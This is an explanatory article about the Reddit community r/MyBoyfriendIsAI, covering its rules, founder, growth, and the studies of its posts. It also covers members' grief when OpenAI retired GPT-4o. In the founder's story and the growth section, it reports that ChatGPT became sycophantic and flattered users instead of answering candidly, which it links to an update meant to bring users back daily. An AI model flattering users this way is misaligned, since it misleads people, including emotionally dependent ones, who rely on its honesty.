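# r/MyBoyfriendIsAI: the Reddit community for people in relationships with AI chatbots

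## What is r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and how did it become widely known?

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is a forum on the website Reddit for adults who are in romantic relationships with AI chatbots. A woman who goes by the name Ayrin started it in 2024, the year she fell for a boyfriend persona that she had set up on ChatGPT. At the beginning of 2025 it had a couple of hundred members. In February 2026 it had 48,000. During the year in between, newspapers profiled people in such relationships, strangers on X passed members' posts around to laugh at, and researchers began to study the group.

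Reddit consists of many thousands of such forums, called subreddits, whose names start with "r/". People write under pseudonyms. Some users volunteer as moderators and enforce each subreddit's rules, while everyone else comments and votes posts up or down. Reddit says both groups shape the community's culture.

An AI companion here means a chatbot, or a persona run on one, that a person treats as a partner or friend. Some companies sell apps, such as Replika, for this purpose. Most members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI instead use a general-purpose chatbot, usually ChatGPT. They give it a name and a personality through written instructions, or let its manner develop over months of conversation. The company that runs the chatbot mostly has other customers in mind, so it may change the chatbot's manner for reasons unrelated to these relationships.

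The subreddit's description welcomes people with AI girlfriends, best friends and non-binary partners as well as boyfriends, though its name suggests women with male companions. In a 2025 MIT Media Lab study, *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues found a sister forum, r/MyGirlfriendIsAI, with a single post.

New members often introduce their companion with an AI-generated picture of the two of them together. They then post much of what other couples post, including anniversaries, engagement rings and trips, though the trips are simulated. One member shared a two-month anniversary picture that they loved, in which the companion had two left arms. Other threads are practical, such as which chatbot has the warmest manner or what to do when a companion seems to have lost its memory. In *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI*, the blogger metmerthe (2025), who read the forum for a while that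 August, also describes many long personal histories, often from people who described themselves as neurodivergent and felt that nobody around them took the relationship seriously.

### The rules

The group describes itself as "a restricted community", which on Reddit means that anyone can read it but only approved users can post. The moderators admit only adults and forbid companions depicted as minors. Ayrin told CBS that people should be 26 before they start a relationship with an AI companion, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine that interviewed one of her fellow moderators in 2025. He disagreed, and thought that protection comes from understanding how the technology works, whatever a person's age.

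Posts must be at least 95% human-written, except in threads set aside for AI text. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this rule as a way to keep conversation among humans authentic, but they don't quote a moderator saying so. The subreddit also bans political discussion, but they give no reason for the ban. Other rules protect members' privacy and require warnings on sensitive material. Members are supposed to report hostile posts instead of arguing with them.

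The community's most discussed rule bans debate about whether AI is sentient or conscious. Members voted for the ban, and the moderators say such talk "tends to derail what the community is about". The moderator who spoke to Information Age said that early on, some members had claimed their companions were conscious, or even telepathic. He wanted the group to stick to what people can observe. He said companions in effect stop existing when the user closes the app, although the feelings are real.

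*Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Justice, instead describes the forum as an echo chamber in which moderators delete awkward questions and ban the people who ask them. Both accounts of the rule can be true, since a ban on the subject silences members who think their companions are alive as well as visitors who want to tell them otherwise. It also makes the forum a poor place to find out what members believe, because some may think their companions are conscious but not write it. The moderators apply the rule to researchers too. A University of Toronto team that wanted to survey members had to drop its questions about how human the companions seemed, because these might imply consciousness.

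### The founder

Ayrin told her story to The New York Times twice, eleven months apart, and the two tellings differ a good deal.

In *She Is in Love With ChatGPT*, Hill (2025) profiled her that January, when she was 28 and studying to be a nurse. The summer before, she had seen an Instagram video of a woman asking ChatGPT to play a boyfriend. She signed up and wrote a few lines in the settings telling the chatbot to answer as her boyfriend. The persona took the name Leo. She talked to it on breaks at work and between exercises at the gym, had it quiz her on anatomy, and in one week spent 56 hours in the app. ChatGPT could process only about 30,000 words of a conversation, so about once a week she had to start again with a version that had lost the details. She grieved each time as if she had gone through a breakup, and by the time of the profile she was on the twentieth version. She told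 Hill that she did not believe Leo was real but that her feelings were, and that she could not imagine the relationship ever ending.

By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, and in June she cancelled her subscription. The Times published a follow-up in December, and the Oman Observer reprinted it as *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025).

She said that Leo had become sycophantic starting in January, agreeing with her and flattering her instead of answering candidly. She had valued Leo sometimes telling her when she was wrong, and she saw no reason to trust advice from a chatbot that agreed with everything. The Times had found separately that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, changed the chatbot early that year to bring users back every day, and made it overly agreeable in the process. Meanwhile, the subreddit had given her human friends. Their group chat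 was busy around the clock, as available as Leo had ever been, and keeping Leo up to date began to feel like a chore. She became especially close to one of these friends, and later met him and others from the group in London.

People on either side of the argument about AI companions could use her story. But she told it months after the event, and the two causes overlapped so closely that even she would struggle to say how much each contributed.

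Sources differ slightly on when she founded the group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT put it in December 2024. *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship* (Coppolillo and Ferrara, 2026), a study of members' activity across Reddit, puts it in August 2024, and The Justice and metmerthe both give the date as 1 August. August is more likely, because the MIT researchers could retrieve only the posts with the most votes, and the earliest posts may not have drawn enough votes to be included when the forum had so few members.

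### From a few hundred members to 48,000

The group had 1,000 members in April 2025 and over 5,300 in July, according to Information Age. InsideHook's *I'm Dating an AI Chatbot. My Girlfriend Is Jealous* (2025) links this growth to a ChatGPT update of 25 April that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. OpenAI soon withdrew the update, and the timing does not prove that it attracted members. The flattery put off the group's founder, but there is no sign in the membership figures that it put off newcomers.

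On August 7, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the warm-mannered model that many companions ran on, with GPT-5, and members' distress made news. Around then, metmerthe put the membership at 15,000 and noted that it had almost doubled in the few days it took to write the post. Woznicki, in *"My Boyfriend is AI" is a real community*, put it above 23,000, apparently before the end of August. Williams reported more than 27,000 in *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, an MIT Technology Review article on the MIT findings. The researchers, who published in September, gave the same figure. Membership was about 28,000 in October and 39,000 in December, and reached 48,000 the following February, shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good.

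These figures overstate the number of people in AI relationships who take part. Joining a subreddit takes one click, and membership rose fastest while the forum was attracting outside attention, so some of the new members were surely onlookers. Coppolillo and Ferrara found about 3,000 people who had posted or commented more than five times by September 2025, roughly a tenth of the follower count they report.

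*They Fell in Love With A.I. Chatbots*, by Kraft, gives a larger figure of more than 85,000, but this counts weekly visitors, not members. *Large Language Lovers*, the Toronto study by Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), reports over 75,000 members but gives no date for the figure. The group had 48,000 members in February 2026, so it would have had to grow by more than half in a few months to reach that number. The figure is close to the visitor counts from the end of 2025 and may be one of those counts, misreported as membership.

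### What the press showed

The profiles gave readers the most detail. They include Hill's, Information Age's interview with the moderator, and The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her 'beautiful little AI family' changed everything* (2025). The Globe article is a long portrait of a Connecticut woman who turned to ChatGPT during a depression and created a household of companions. The reporter interviewed her friends and quoted a letter from her therapist, who had watched her become calmer and more hopeful and urged her to let the companions complement the people in her life, not replace them.

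A reporter can follow one person for months and interview the people around them, which nobody can do by reading posts. But reporters depend on people who agree to be interviewed and photographed, and someone who is ashamed of their attachment to a chatbot, or whose attachment ended badly, is less likely to do so. One woman's recovery, however well documented, also doesn't show how many others recovered.

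When GPT-5 came out, news outlets reported that some users were grieving for their AI companions. The Guardian's *AI lovers grieve loss of ChatGPT's old model* (22 August 2025) describes users who found the new model less chatty and less fun, including one who compared the change to saying goodbye to someone they knew. Futurism's *Mourning Women Say OpenAI Killed Their AI Boyfriends* covers angrier users, who were quitting ChatGPT or trying to move their companions to another company's chatbot. These stories showed that a routine product decision could feel like a bereavement, though they drew on the people who were most upset. Lee and colleagues later heard from a few users who preferred GPT-5, one of them because the companion was no longer mindlessly sycophantic.

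The members' grief also drew mockery. The Futurism article describes a member's farewell letter to her companion and the jeers it drew under a viral X post, and the article's writer ends by declaring humanity "cooked". metmerthe watched screenshots from the forum turn into memes. For laughs, InsideHook's writer courted, married and divorced a chatbot within a few dozen messages.

Most members seemed to know that their companions are not conscious, according to outsiders who spent time on the forum, though a screenshot of a love letter can't show whether its writer knows this. InsideHook's writer reported that members mostly acknowledge it. metmerthe, a fairly severe critic, thought the same of the majority but suspected that some believed otherwise. The forum's moderators delete claims of sentience, however, so both writers probably somewhat overestimated how many members hold this view.

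### What the attention cost

In August 2025, as the forum's posts spread across social media, the subreddit restricted posting to approved members. InsideHook reported that new posts were largely about fighting off trolls and struggling to find community. Members had come to distrust silent readers, and had some reason to. In *Mine Is Really Alive*, a New York magazine article published that November, Shapiro (2025) mentions death threats, accusations of mental illness, and a group that split twice.

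Some members fought back. One who received a message calling them insane laughed about it with their companion, turned the insult into a celebratory picture and posted it. Lee and colleagues found similar defiance in 41,867 posts and comments from the subreddit, which they scored for how pleasant, intense and in control the language sounded. When members wrote about outsiders, their language was less pleasant than usual by about 0.25 standard deviations, more intense by 0.4 and more in control by 0.5. These differences are small to moderate, but they fit people who are annoyed and arguing back better than people who are intimidated.

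For the same study, researchers interviewed 13 volunteers with AI companions in the last months of 2025. They found that as public interest grew, these people tended to prefer private or invitation-only forums, such as servers on the chat app Discord. The interviewees felt that a visible relationship on Reddit invited harassment. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't establish how many people moved. The subreddit kept gaining members throughout, so there was no mass departure, and some people may well read the public forum but save anything personal for a private one. If so, posts on the subreddit from late 2025 onwards reveal less about members' lives than earlier ones.

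People with AI companions also disagree among themselves about what a companion is. One interviewee told Lee and colleagues that there are "two camps". One believes a companion is a machine that reflects what its user puts in, and the other suspects there is a little more to it. People who raise the second view on Reddit are often told that they are mentally ill and should go outside. They cannot raise it at all in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and the researchers say the two camps are drifting into separate spaces.

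## What have researchers learned from the subreddit, and how reliable are their figures?

The best-known figures about the community come from the MIT Media Lab study, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues posted online in September 2025. Williams reported at the time that the paper was going through peer review. In July 2026 the lab's website still listed no journal or conference for it, so the study was still a preprint.

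### How the MIT researchers sorted the posts

The researchers collected 1,506 top-ranked posts, meaning those with the most votes. They used an embedding model to turn each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings. An algorithm then grouped the posts whose lists were most alike. The researchers settled on six groups using the "elbow method", which means adding groups until another one would hardly make the posts within each group more similar.

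The six themes are fairly even in size. Pictures of members with their companions account for 19.9% of posts, relationships with ChatGPT in particular for 18.3%, dating and romance for 17.0%, coping with model updates and loss for 16.7%, introductions of a new partner for 16.5%, and support among members for 11.6%. A post about a wedding picture that ChatGPT drew could fit three of these themes, but the algorithm puts each post in only one, so the shares show only roughly what members post about.

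The researchers wrote 19 classifiers to find out what members reported about their lives. Each was a set of instructions for a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to read each post and sort it into fixed categories. One covered how the relationship began, for example, and another covered harms.

By this count, 10.2% of posts describe a relationship that began unintentionally, most often while the person was using the chatbot for some task, and 6.5% describe one the person sought. ChatGPT appears in 36.7% of posts, Claude in 3.5%, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. The most common benefits are reduced loneliness (12.2%) and having someone always available (11.9%). Another 6.2% of posts report better mental health, and 4.2% credit a companion with help in a crisis. Emotional dependence or addiction appears in 9.5% of posts, some confusion about what is real in 4.6%, avoidance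 of relationships with people in 4.3%, and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. The model classified 25.4% of posts as reporting a clear net benefit to the person's life and 3.0% as reporting a clear net harm.

### What the percentages are percentages of

These are shares of all 1,506 posts, including the many that never touch on the question. Only 16.7% of posts, about 250, say how the relationship began. The 10.2% that began unintentionally are therefore 10.2 ÷ 16.7, or about 61%, of the posts that say anything on the matter. The same division changes the other results:

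| What the post reports | Share of all posts | Posts that address the question | Share of those posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship began unintentionally | 10.2% | 16.7% | 61% |
| Relationship was sought | 6.5% | 16.7% | 39% |
| Net benefit to the person's life | 25.4% | 30.7% | 83% |
| Net harm to the person's life | 3.0% | 30.7% | 10% |
| Better relationships with people | 3.1% | 9.1% | 34% |
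| Worse relationships with people | 2.0% | 9.1% | 22% |

Most posts don't discuss whether the relationship was a net benefit, so although 25.4% report one, it doesn't follow that three-quarters of members got none. People who volunteer a verdict on their relationship, in a forum for such relationships, are probably not typical even of the forum, so 83% isn't the share of members who benefit either. The last two rows are much less lopsided than the two above them. They total about 47 posts against 30, too few to say much about whether companions help or hurt people's other relationships.

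Two of the study's figures are easy to misread. The researchers write in their overview that 72.1% of members are single, but that figure covers posts whose writers are single or don't mention a partner, and someone posting a picture of an AI boyfriend has little reason to mention a human partner. They also found that 71.0% of posts report no harm, which means only that those posts don't mention any. The harm classifier gave an answer for 90.0% of posts, so about 19% mention a harm, and roughly half of those mention dependence.

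Posts that describe dependence outnumber those classed as net harm by three to one, so at least two-thirds of them did not count as net harm. Some members evidently depend on a companion and think it worth it. One wrote of panicking at the thought of losing theirs, granted that this might be dependence, and said they didn't care. Another classifier rated how much risk each writer seemed to be in, and its results are more worrying than the 3.0% figure for net harm. It placed 17.1% of posts in a category for people who know they have a problem and struggle to deal with it, and a further 6.3% in more serious categories. The researchers call this an "objective risk assessment", but "objective" is too strong a word for a language model's impression of someone's life from a single post.

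### Do people really stumble into these relationships?

The study's most quoted finding is probably that people fall into these relationships by accident. Other evidence supports this. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), another version of the University of Toronto study, reports that none of the 13 interviewees had set out to find a romance. Several had begun by using a chatbot for job applications, work advice, or writing.

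Still, members have a reason to tell the story this way. Pataranutaporn and colleagues noticed that introductions follow a pattern in which newcomers stress that they never went looking for a companion and often add that they aren't lonely. The researchers think this helps members seem like sensible people who fell in love by chance. If so, some of the 61% may reflect what is respectable to say in an introduction. The forum's founder, for one, signed up for ChatGPT to try out a boyfriend persona.

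Constanze Albrecht, one of the MIT researchers, went further when she told Williams that this could happen to anyone who uses such chatbots normally. The study can't support that, because it includes only people who already had a companion or an interest in one. Researchers would have to follow ordinary users to learn how often they become attached.

The figures show that members of this forum mostly use ChatGPT, but its large lead over Replika doesn't mean that people in general prefer it for companionship. The MIT researchers acknowledge that Replika has busy subreddits of its own, so its users have less need of this one.

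### How well two models agreed

The researchers compared Claude's sorting with a second language model's. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.516, where 1 means that two raters rank the same items identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. They also report a Jaccard index of 0.506, which is the number of labels that both models gave divided by the number that at least one of them gave. If the two models gave equally many labels, about a third of each model's labels had no match in the other's.

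That is moderate agreement. It was probably better on plain matters, such as which chatbot a post names, than on matters of judgement, such as whether a companion has done someone net harm. Labelling errors affect the smallest categories most. Net harm comprises about 45 posts, so labelling a few dozen posts differently could double the figure or cut it to almost nothing. Large differences, such as ChatGPT's lead over Replika or the surplus of benefit over harm, would remain even if many posts were mislabelled. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two models can misread a post in the same way.

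### Which posts the researchers saw

Even if the MIT researchers had categorized every post correctly, their choice of posts would still be a problem. They attribute their reliance on top-ranked posts to Reddit's programming interface (API), but other teams gathered more data through it. Coppolillo and Ferrara collected over 5,000 posts and 70,000 comments from the subreddit up to September 2025. The MIT sample has less than a third as many posts and no comments. Lee and colleagues included the newest posts as well as the top-ranked ones, along with the comments.

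Members tend to upvote posts they enjoy or find moving, so a charming couple picture does well and a lukewarm post about a companion who has become a bit dull probably doesn't. Lee and colleagues found that model changes and ways of coping with them took up 33.4% of the discussion, twice the share of the closest MIT theme. Popularity can't explain the whole gap, because they used a different grouping method and collected their data later in 2025, when more members had lived through the switch to GPT-5. But the MIT shares clearly aren't a fixed measure of what members talk about.

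The sample also misses most people who gave up on their companions. In the MIT data, 25.8% of posts express a plan to continue the relationship, and 0.7% (about 11 posts) express a plan to cut down or quit. People who quit have little reason to keep posting, and those who regret the relationship might feel awkward saying so in an openly supportive forum. This bias almost certainly makes the balance of benefit and harm look better than it is, but nobody can say by how much without finding the people who left.

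The researchers also did not test cause and effect, since they had no comparison group and did not follow anyone over time. A member may feel less lonely because of the companion, a new medicine, or the forum itself, where Ayrin found her human friends. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, combined social media data with 18 interviews and reports a more mixed result. AI companion users' posts showed more expression of grief and more focus on other people, but also more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

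### What members do elsewhere on Reddit

Coppolillo and Ferrara studied where else on Reddit the forum's members spend their time. They collected everything its roughly 3,000 active members had posted across the site since January 2023, more than 67,000 posts in 2,048 subreddits.

Reddit doesn't publish its users' gender, so the researchers had a program guess it from each person's writing. It classed about 63% as female. They then used the guesses to classify each subreddit as mostly male or mostly female, and compared the results with an existing dataset. The two agreed 67% of the time, which isn't much better than the 50% expected by chance. Random errors would pull the figure towards 50%, so the true share of women could be higher than 63%. It could be lower if the program tends to classify writing about feelings and relationships as female. Eleven of the 13 people in the Toronto interviews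 were women, which makes a female majority more believable but doesn't show how large it is.

The researchers also scored posts for toxicity, using a program trained to detect abusive comments. Scores were low in most of the subreddits. The researchers then examined the 475 people, nearly 16% of the total, who also took part in one of 16 gender-focused forums. These people's posts were least toxic in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, more toxic in the other subreddits they used, and most toxic in the gender-focused ones. Their posts also scored higher for toxicity than those of a random sample of other members, both in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and elsewhere.

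These findings are easy to overinterpret. The two gender-focused forums with the most members from this group, r/AskMenAdvice and r/AskMen, are general advice forums. The researchers class only four of the 16 as radical or extremist, including r/Feminism, and at most 5% of the active members used any of the four. The researchers suggest that gender-focused forums might amplify toxicity, but it is equally possible that angry people seek out such forums. Strict moderation could produce the low scores in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whatever the members' temperament.

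The "pathways" in the paper's title are the part most likely to mislead. The researchers drew a link from one subreddit to another whenever someone posted in the first before ever posting in the second. That person might have waited two years and posted in a hundred other forums in between, so a link doesn't mean that one forum led to the other. The most common link into r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, from r/AIGirlfriend, has 21,434 "occurrences", seven times the number of people in the study. Each person can make only one first post in a forum, so the figure can't be a count of people. Among the longer routes, the one from r/ChatGPT through a forum for the video game Diablo 4 has 1,180 occurrences, almost exactly as many as the one through a forum for ChatGPT prompts. This suggests that the researchers got these numbers by chaining links together in the network, not by counting routes that people took.

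### Other companion subreddits

Two later papers cover a wider set of forums. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) started with the complete histories of 60 subreddits, nearly 1.4 million posts from 2017 to August 2025. They filtered these down to 3,292 posts in which people clearly described their own romantic or sexual involvement with an AI companion, regardless of how popular the posts were.

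Technical issues made up 31.0% of posts, the companies' rules and moderation 25.7%, unwanted behaviour by the chatbot 20.2%, and users' own behaviour and its consequences, such as attachment or compulsive use, 17.0%. Only 6.1% were mainly about the intimate relationship, and that share shrank over the years. In the MIT sample, by contrast, couple pictures, romance and introductions together made up 53%.

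Part of that gap may come from the MIT team's reliance on popular posts, but the two papers also cover different people. Five forums for users of Replika and Character.AI supplied 93.6% of the posts in *Technically Love*. Its sample may also overrepresent posts about problems, because Chang and colleagues found their first set of relationship posts by searching for phrases typical of four stages of a relationship, two of which were conflict and breakup. One of the phrases was "bug ruined our chats". Nine in ten people posted only once, so the change over time reflects a change in who was posting or in the topics of the posts, and can't show that individuals grew disenchanted.

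For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) had three language models from different companies label 5,504 posts from eight groups of companion forums, and used the majority label. He found the posts by searching for phrases such as "soulmate" and "my AI", which should favour posts about relationships, yet only 45% were about the writer's own companion. Of these, 33% expressed positive emotion, 18% negative, 16% both, and the rest none. All three models agreed on only half to three-fifths of the labels, depending on the question. Fabes also labelled a sample of 125 posts, weighted towards difficult cases, without seeing the models' answers. His labels matched theirs about 87% of the time.

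In both papers, then, much of the discussion in companion forums is about the product and the company behind it. Fabes also found that people writing about their own companions are more often positive than negative, by a little under two to one. The MIT ratio of net benefit to net harm is more than eight to one. These ratios don't contradict each other, because one measures the mood of posts and the other measures companions' effects on people's lives, but the difference suggests caution about applying the MIT ratio to AI companions in general. Fabes's paper also provides little information about r/MyBoyfriendIsAI itself, since only about 350 of his posts came from there and he gives no separate results for them.

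### Studying members without asking them

The MIT researchers did not ask permission from the people whose posts they quote. They argue that Reddit users know their posts are public, that pseudonyms protect people's identities, and that a public subreddit carries no expectation of privacy, but they concede that members may not have expected academics to study them. They also say they took a non-judgemental approach and wanted to reduce the stigma that members face. That is a decent aim, but it could have influenced how they interpreted ambiguous results.

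The defence is weakest on quotation. The paper reproduces members' words at length, along with companions' names and pictures that members made. Anyone who pastes a distinctive sentence into a search engine may find the member's account and everything else they have posted. A pseudonym gives little protection to people who have faced organised mockery. Chang and colleagues, whose ethics board also exempted research on public posts, lightly reworded their quotations to make them harder to find. Coppolillo and Ferrara quote nobody, but they assembled 3,000 people's activity across all of Reddit, which is intrusive in a different way. Someone who posts about a companion in one forum and about their faith or loneliness in another may not expect anyone to connect the two.

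Lee and colleagues show that researchers can involve the subreddit's moderators in a study. They obtained approval from their university's ethics board, told the moderators what they were doing, revised their questions several times at the moderators' request, and left out companions' names. As a result, they dropped the questions about how humanlike the companions seem for this subreddit. They received 502 survey responses across several communities but kept only 43, because the rest were spam or implausible.

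## What happened to members when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it gave no notice and brought the model back within days. In February 2026 it gave 15 days' notice and did not reverse the decision. By then, many members had spent a year or more with a companion that ran on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

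### What a companion on ChatGPT is made of

ChatGPT's replies come from a model, a trained neural network. The text that makes a companion particular to one user is stored outside the model. It includes the user's instructions, the notes ChatGPT has saved about the user, and their past chats. Each time the user sends a message, ChatGPT passes it to the model along with some of this text, and the model generates a reply based on both.

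When OpenAI replaces the model, the new one receives the same text, so the companion keeps its name, its backstory and its pet names for the user. Its manner of speech changes, because much of that came from how GPT-4o tended to write rather than from the text.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people on five subreddits, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, wrote about losing a companion. Many treated the companion as someone separate from the model, who could move to another one. One wrote that theirs had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid", a companion app. A small minority thought the companion was the model, including one person with a family of companions on GPT-4o who had concluded that the GPT-5 versions would have all the memories but wouldn't be the same beings. Either view can be held without misunderstanding the technology,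 because a move keeps the text but changes the neural network, and technical facts can't settle which of the two was the partner.

The researchers downloaded the posts on 7 January 2026, so their study covers the August replacement but not the February retirement. A language model flagged posts that might be about a relationship ending or being disrupted, and the researchers analysed about 800 posts by hand. The model flagged 1,086 of the 4,755 usable posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, or 23%. That share is probably too high, because in a test on 500 posts, human readers rejected about four in ten of the posts it flagged. r/CharacterAI supplied 84% of all flagged posts, so the patterns the researchers describe may fit users of that app better than members of this forum.

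### The replacement in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. During the launch presentation, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. According to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), an account lost access to the older models once it had GPT-5, and its existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. So a member who went back to a conversation with their companion got the next reply from a different model.

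The subreddit filled with long posts about lost companions, according to a Verge report quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). One person was scared to talk to GPT-5 because it "feels like cheating".

Altman responded on Reddit the next day, writing that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates the return to 9 August. On 12 August Altman announced that all paying users had the model by default and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it. Free users did not get it back.

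In a post on X, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He called the sudden removal a mistake, but in saying so he mentioned only users who depended on the old models "in their workflows". He was warier about emotional attachment. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as not wanting the AI to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile people.

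Later that week Altman had dinner with a group of reporters, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the conversation. He admitted OpenAI had "screwed some things up". The company had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade. Referring to forums such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, he said only "a very small percentage of people" were in such relationships. He had felt no grief over GPT-4o himself.

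### The changes in autumn 2025

Paying members had GPT-4o back, but it no longer wrote every reply. On 2 September OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, even if the user had chosen a different model. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat about "sensitive and emotional topics", as Wu recounts.

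People with AI companions talk about emotional topics much of the time, so ChatGPT could now switch from the partner's voice to a different one just when a member most wanted the partner. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote people who described their companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer" or complained that the chatbot kept slipping out of character. The researchers did not measure how often this happened, and OpenAI published no figure for it.

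In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and added "I hope it dies soon". ("Aligned" means behaving as its makers intend.) The post later disappeared, but campaigners for the model had already taken it as a clear example of contempt.

### The retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to add settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

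OpenAI did not say which users it was counting. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* gives ChatGPT 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and Daring Fireball gives it 800 million users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, that would be 700,000 to 800,000 people, around 15 times the subreddit's membership. The number would be smaller if it meant daily users. If it meant subscribers, 0.1% would be 10,000 people for every 10 million.

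Either way, the figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted people on the free plan, it included people who had no way to choose the model. The figure also doesn't measure how many people used it as a companion, because many of those who chose it were writing fiction or doing office work.

On 13 February, one of the subreddit's top posts came from a member who was alternating between panic and tears at the office, according to *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026). A petition to save the model had gathered 20,500 signatures.

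Members who switched to a newer model could not always stay on it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1, which it had presented as an improvement in warmth, on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 on the day GPT-4o was withdrawn had to move it again 26 days later.

### What members did next

Many people tried to save records of their companions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found people exporting their chat logs, summarising the companion's character, and copying instructions and memories to give to another model. One person went through an entire chat history to "transfer the essence" of the personality.

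People who tried to move their companions to another model had mixed results. One person had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. Another tried GPT-5.2 before the retirement date, found that the companion "wasn't even there" and would not answer to its name, and cancelled the subscription. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* covers people searching for another service before the cut-off. Switching companies doesn't remove the risk of losing a companion to an upgrade. One person in the five-subreddit study already had a companion on Claude and wrote that an upgrade there had "destroyed" her.

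Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI still offered the model to software developers through its API. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and the newest remaining version dates from November 2024. Anyone who rebuilt a companion through the API after that removal got an older GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to.

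Others stayed with ChatGPT and got used to the change. One man told the Guardian he had learned to adjust to similar changes on other services, though the first had made him wonder whether to leave a partner "owned and controlled by a corporation". Another user compared the August switch to someone moving all the furniture in her house.

Some people ended the relationship themselves. In the five-subreddit study, one person gave up a companion by setting firm rules, including no last message and no replacement. Another credited a companion with giving them the confidence to change their life offline, and left to live that new life. People who chose to leave seemed to reach closure more easily than people whose companion had been changed by a company. The comparison is a bit unfair, because people who decide to leave have probably done some of their grieving before they post about it.

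People who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to reverse it. One kept loading archived letters and memories into the chatbot, watched the companion fail again each time, and called the cycle an addiction. OpenAI may have unintentionally encouraged such hopes in August, when it brought the model back after people protested.

How many members took each of these courses is unknown, because studies of posts miss the people who left quietly.

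### What the #Keep4o campaigners objected to

The campaign on X was much larger than the subreddit, and many participants had no AI partner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained.

About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks. Each figure includes the 6% of posts that did both. Almost 59% of posts fitted none of the ten themes. Of the rest, about two-thirds expressed attachment. All the posts came from 381 accounts, so the sample is narrower than the number of posts suggests.

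Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any way used the language of users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Most of the difference came from only 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which mentioned rights. It is unsurprising that people who feel forced into something write about their rights, but complaints about choice showed no clear link with grief. The campaign may have contained two fairly separate grievances, one about losing a companion and the other about a company removing what its customers had paid for.

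In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X. He found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which had more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. He attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but he did not measure that tendency.

Some of the gap is probably real because it is so large, but I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size. Naito and a language model each sorted the posts, and he made the final decision where they disagreed. His rule was to put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. He reports an agreement score of 0.82 after correcting for chance, but he and the model disagreed on 18% of posts, which gives a corrected score of about 0.7.

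Wu's August 2026 study is by far the largest, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. A language model classified 22,879 of the posts as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

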